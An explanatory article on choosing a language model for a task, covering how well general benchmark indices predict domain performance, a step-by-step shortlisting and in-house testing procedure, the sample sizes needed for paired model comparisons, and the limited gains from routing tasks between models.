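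Describing a model with several numbers instead of one improves predictions only a little. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks and predicted each of four benchmarks from the other eleven. The four cover paid professional work, command-line jobs and conversations with customers. The average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained 81%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average would put about 84% of pairs in the right order and the three factors about 86%. The three factors lost their advantage when Zhu replaced the linear formulas with decision trees, though the trees fitted worse overall.

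Zhu also found that release date explains about half of the variation in the general factor, so a leaderboard of models released many months apart is largely a ranking by age.

Asking a chatbot which model to use doesn't help much with a new task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict missing scores from those of similar models. When the prompt included the real names of models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.5 points, lower than their formula's. Without the names it was 4.7 points, so the advantage probably came from scores and reputations it had seen in training. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's estimates explained 50% to 89% of the actual differences between systems on seven benchmarks older than its training data. On eight newer benchmarks, its estimates ordered the systems little better than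 their release dates did.

### Choosing a model step by step

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain a large Rust codebase and has a dozen models to choose from. Testing them all properly would be expensive, so the first step is to shorten the list with a general index. Among the leading models, Epoch AI's maths and software indices have been within about four points of the general one. A model seven or eight points behind another on the general index could therefore still match it on software if the two have opposite strengths. Dropping every model more than ten points behind the leader is fairly safe, unless a model is so cheap that it would be worth using anyway.

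The second step is to reorder the shortlist by the index for the relevant domain, which here is software. The gaps between domain indices are often no larger than their uncertainty, so this order should decide which models to test first, not which to drop. There is no domain index for written proofs or for Lean, and Epoch AI's maths index mostly reflects final answers, so someone who needs proofs should use a proof benchmark that isn't saturated.

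The third step is to test the remaining three or four models on the company's own work, in Rust and in the harness it plans to use. The language and the harness both matter, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 26 points lower in Rust than in Python, and Claude Opus 5 went from 36 solved tasks to 19 when only the harness changed. The company's past bug fixes are a good source of tasks. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass the tests that the developers wrote for the fix. If the code is private, the answers are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

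Every model should get the same tasks and the same time and spending limits, set to what the company would use in practice. Recording how each model fails is also useful, because a model that writes a correct fix but never submits it may only need a different setting, whereas one that breaks other parts of the program needs closer supervision.

The last step is to compare costs, including the cost of failures. Suppose one model solves 70% of the tasks at $3 per attempt and another solves 60% at $1. If a failed attempt costs *F* dollars of an engineer's time, the average cost per task is 3 + 0.3*F* for the first model and 1 + 0.4*F* for the second. These are equal when *F* is $20. The more expensive model is the better buy if a failure costs more than that, which seems likely for most professional software work. The cheaper one is better when a failure only means trying again.

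### How many tasks a comparison needs

Twenty or thirty tasks are usually too few to show that one good model is better than another. Suppose that the true pass rates are 70% and 60%, and that each model gets its own random set of *n* tasks. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}$$

For the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors, this has to be 0.05, so *n* = 0.45/0.0025 = 180 tasks per model.

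Giving both models the same tasks is cheaper. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the first model solved and *c* is the number that only the second solved, the standard error of the difference, which *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses for comparisons on shared questions, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Tasks that both models solve or both fail do not add to *b* + *c*. Suppose the first model alone solves 20% of tasks, the second alone solves 10%, both solve 50% and neither solves 20%. The pass rates are still 70% and 60%, but the standard error is now √(0.29/*n*), and the gap equals two standard errors at *n* = 0.29/0.0025 = 116 tasks.

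Fewer tasks are needed because models tend to fail on the same ones. If their successes were unrelated, the first model would succeed where the second failed on 28% of tasks, the reverse would happen on 18%, and the company would still need 180 tasks. In 40 pairs of models from an open leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that testing both models on the same questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, compared with the formula for separate samples. At that ratio, the company would need 84 tasks instead of 180.

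Even 116 tasks are not enough to be confident of detecting the gap, because if the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will be smaller than that in about half of tests. For an 80% chance of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors, the company would need about 235 shared tasks.

A company that only has to choose between the two models can use fewer tasks. The better model scores higher about 90% of the time with 50 shared tasks and about 80% of the time with 20. Choosing this way is reasonable if switching later is easy, but the result isn't strong enough evidence to claim that one model is better.

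*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that includes McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. Suppose there are 30 such tasks out of 100, and the first model solved 20 of them. A fair coin flipped 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the result favours the first model but is not conclusive.

Agents also give different results on repeated runs of the same task. A company that can run each model 200 times can get a more reliable estimate from 200 different tasks than from 100 tasks run twice, because new tasks average out both the variation between runs and the luck of which tasks it picked.

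Small gaps are practically impossible to measure this way. If the pass rates differ by 2 points and the models disagree on 30% of tasks, as before, it takes about 3,000 shared tasks for the gap to equal two standard errors. Very few companies have that many, and a 2-point difference is rarely worth measuring. Price, speed or data protection would be a better reason to choose.

### Sending each task to a different model

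If models have different strengths, a buyer might do better by using several. A router is a program that looks at each task and decides which model should get it. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. Most of them performed about equally well, and several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

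| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8 |
| One model for everything, the best on average | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A model that gets the question right, if there is one | 91.6 |

Picking one good model gains 19 points over picking at random, and the best router adds only 4 more. One router, RouterDC, scored 61.3, well below the best single model.

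The fourth row is the most relevant to rankings by task family. Someone who knew in advance which model was best on each dataset would gain about 5 points over using a single model throughout. So in this collection, the best model changes with the kind of task, but a buyer who ignores this loses fairly little. The collection has 33 models of very different strength, and a single strong one can be near the top on most datasets. The loss could be larger for a buyer who works on only one unusual kind of task.

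Some of the large apparent opportunity in the last row is luck. If 33 models each had an independent 10% chance of guessing the answer to a question, at least one would get it right 97% of the time, and no router could predict which one. Real models' guesses aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the final figure.

Routing tasks among models can help more with machine-checked proofs in Dafny than in Lean, because other models solve many of the Dafny tasks that the best model misses but add almost no solved tasks in Lean.

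Trying a cheap model first and passing its failures to a stronger one can work better than guessing in advance which model to use. The two models in the example cost $1 and $3 per attempt. The cheap model solves 60% of the tasks, and the strong one solves half of the rest. Together they solve 80% at an average cost of $2.20 per task, while the strong model alone solves 70% at $3. However, the company has to notice the cheap model's failures. That is easy when a program can check the result, as with a Lean proof or a well-tested function. It is much harder with written proofs or changes to code that has few tests, where a confident wrong answer from the cheap model would not reach the strong one.

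### When a general ranking is enough

A general ranking is enough to choose a model when the candidates are far apart. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, 92% of the predicted orders were right for models at least 5 points apart. An index that combines many benchmarks is a better guide than a single benchmark, where a big lead can mislead. For example, OpenReasoning-Nemotron's lead in Python is misleading for anyone working in Rust.

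A general index is also usually enough when the work is very mixed, as with a general office assistant, because strengths specific to each task family mostly average out. Suppose, in the simple model of general and specific ability, that competing language models have a standard deviation of 2 points in general ability and 3 points in the ability specific to each task family, and that an index measures general ability perfectly. The index then ranks the better of two random models higher about 69% of the time for work in one family, and about 85% of the time for work spread evenly over nine families. Real indices measure general ability with some error, so both figures are a little high.

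When two models rank close together and the buyer needs one for a narrow kind of work, a general ranking is not enough to choose between them, and a test on the buyer's own tasks is worth paying for. Such work includes programming in a rare language, long jobs in a large codebase, and proofs that nobody will check carefully. If the models nearly tie on that test too, either will do, and the buyer can take the cheaper one.
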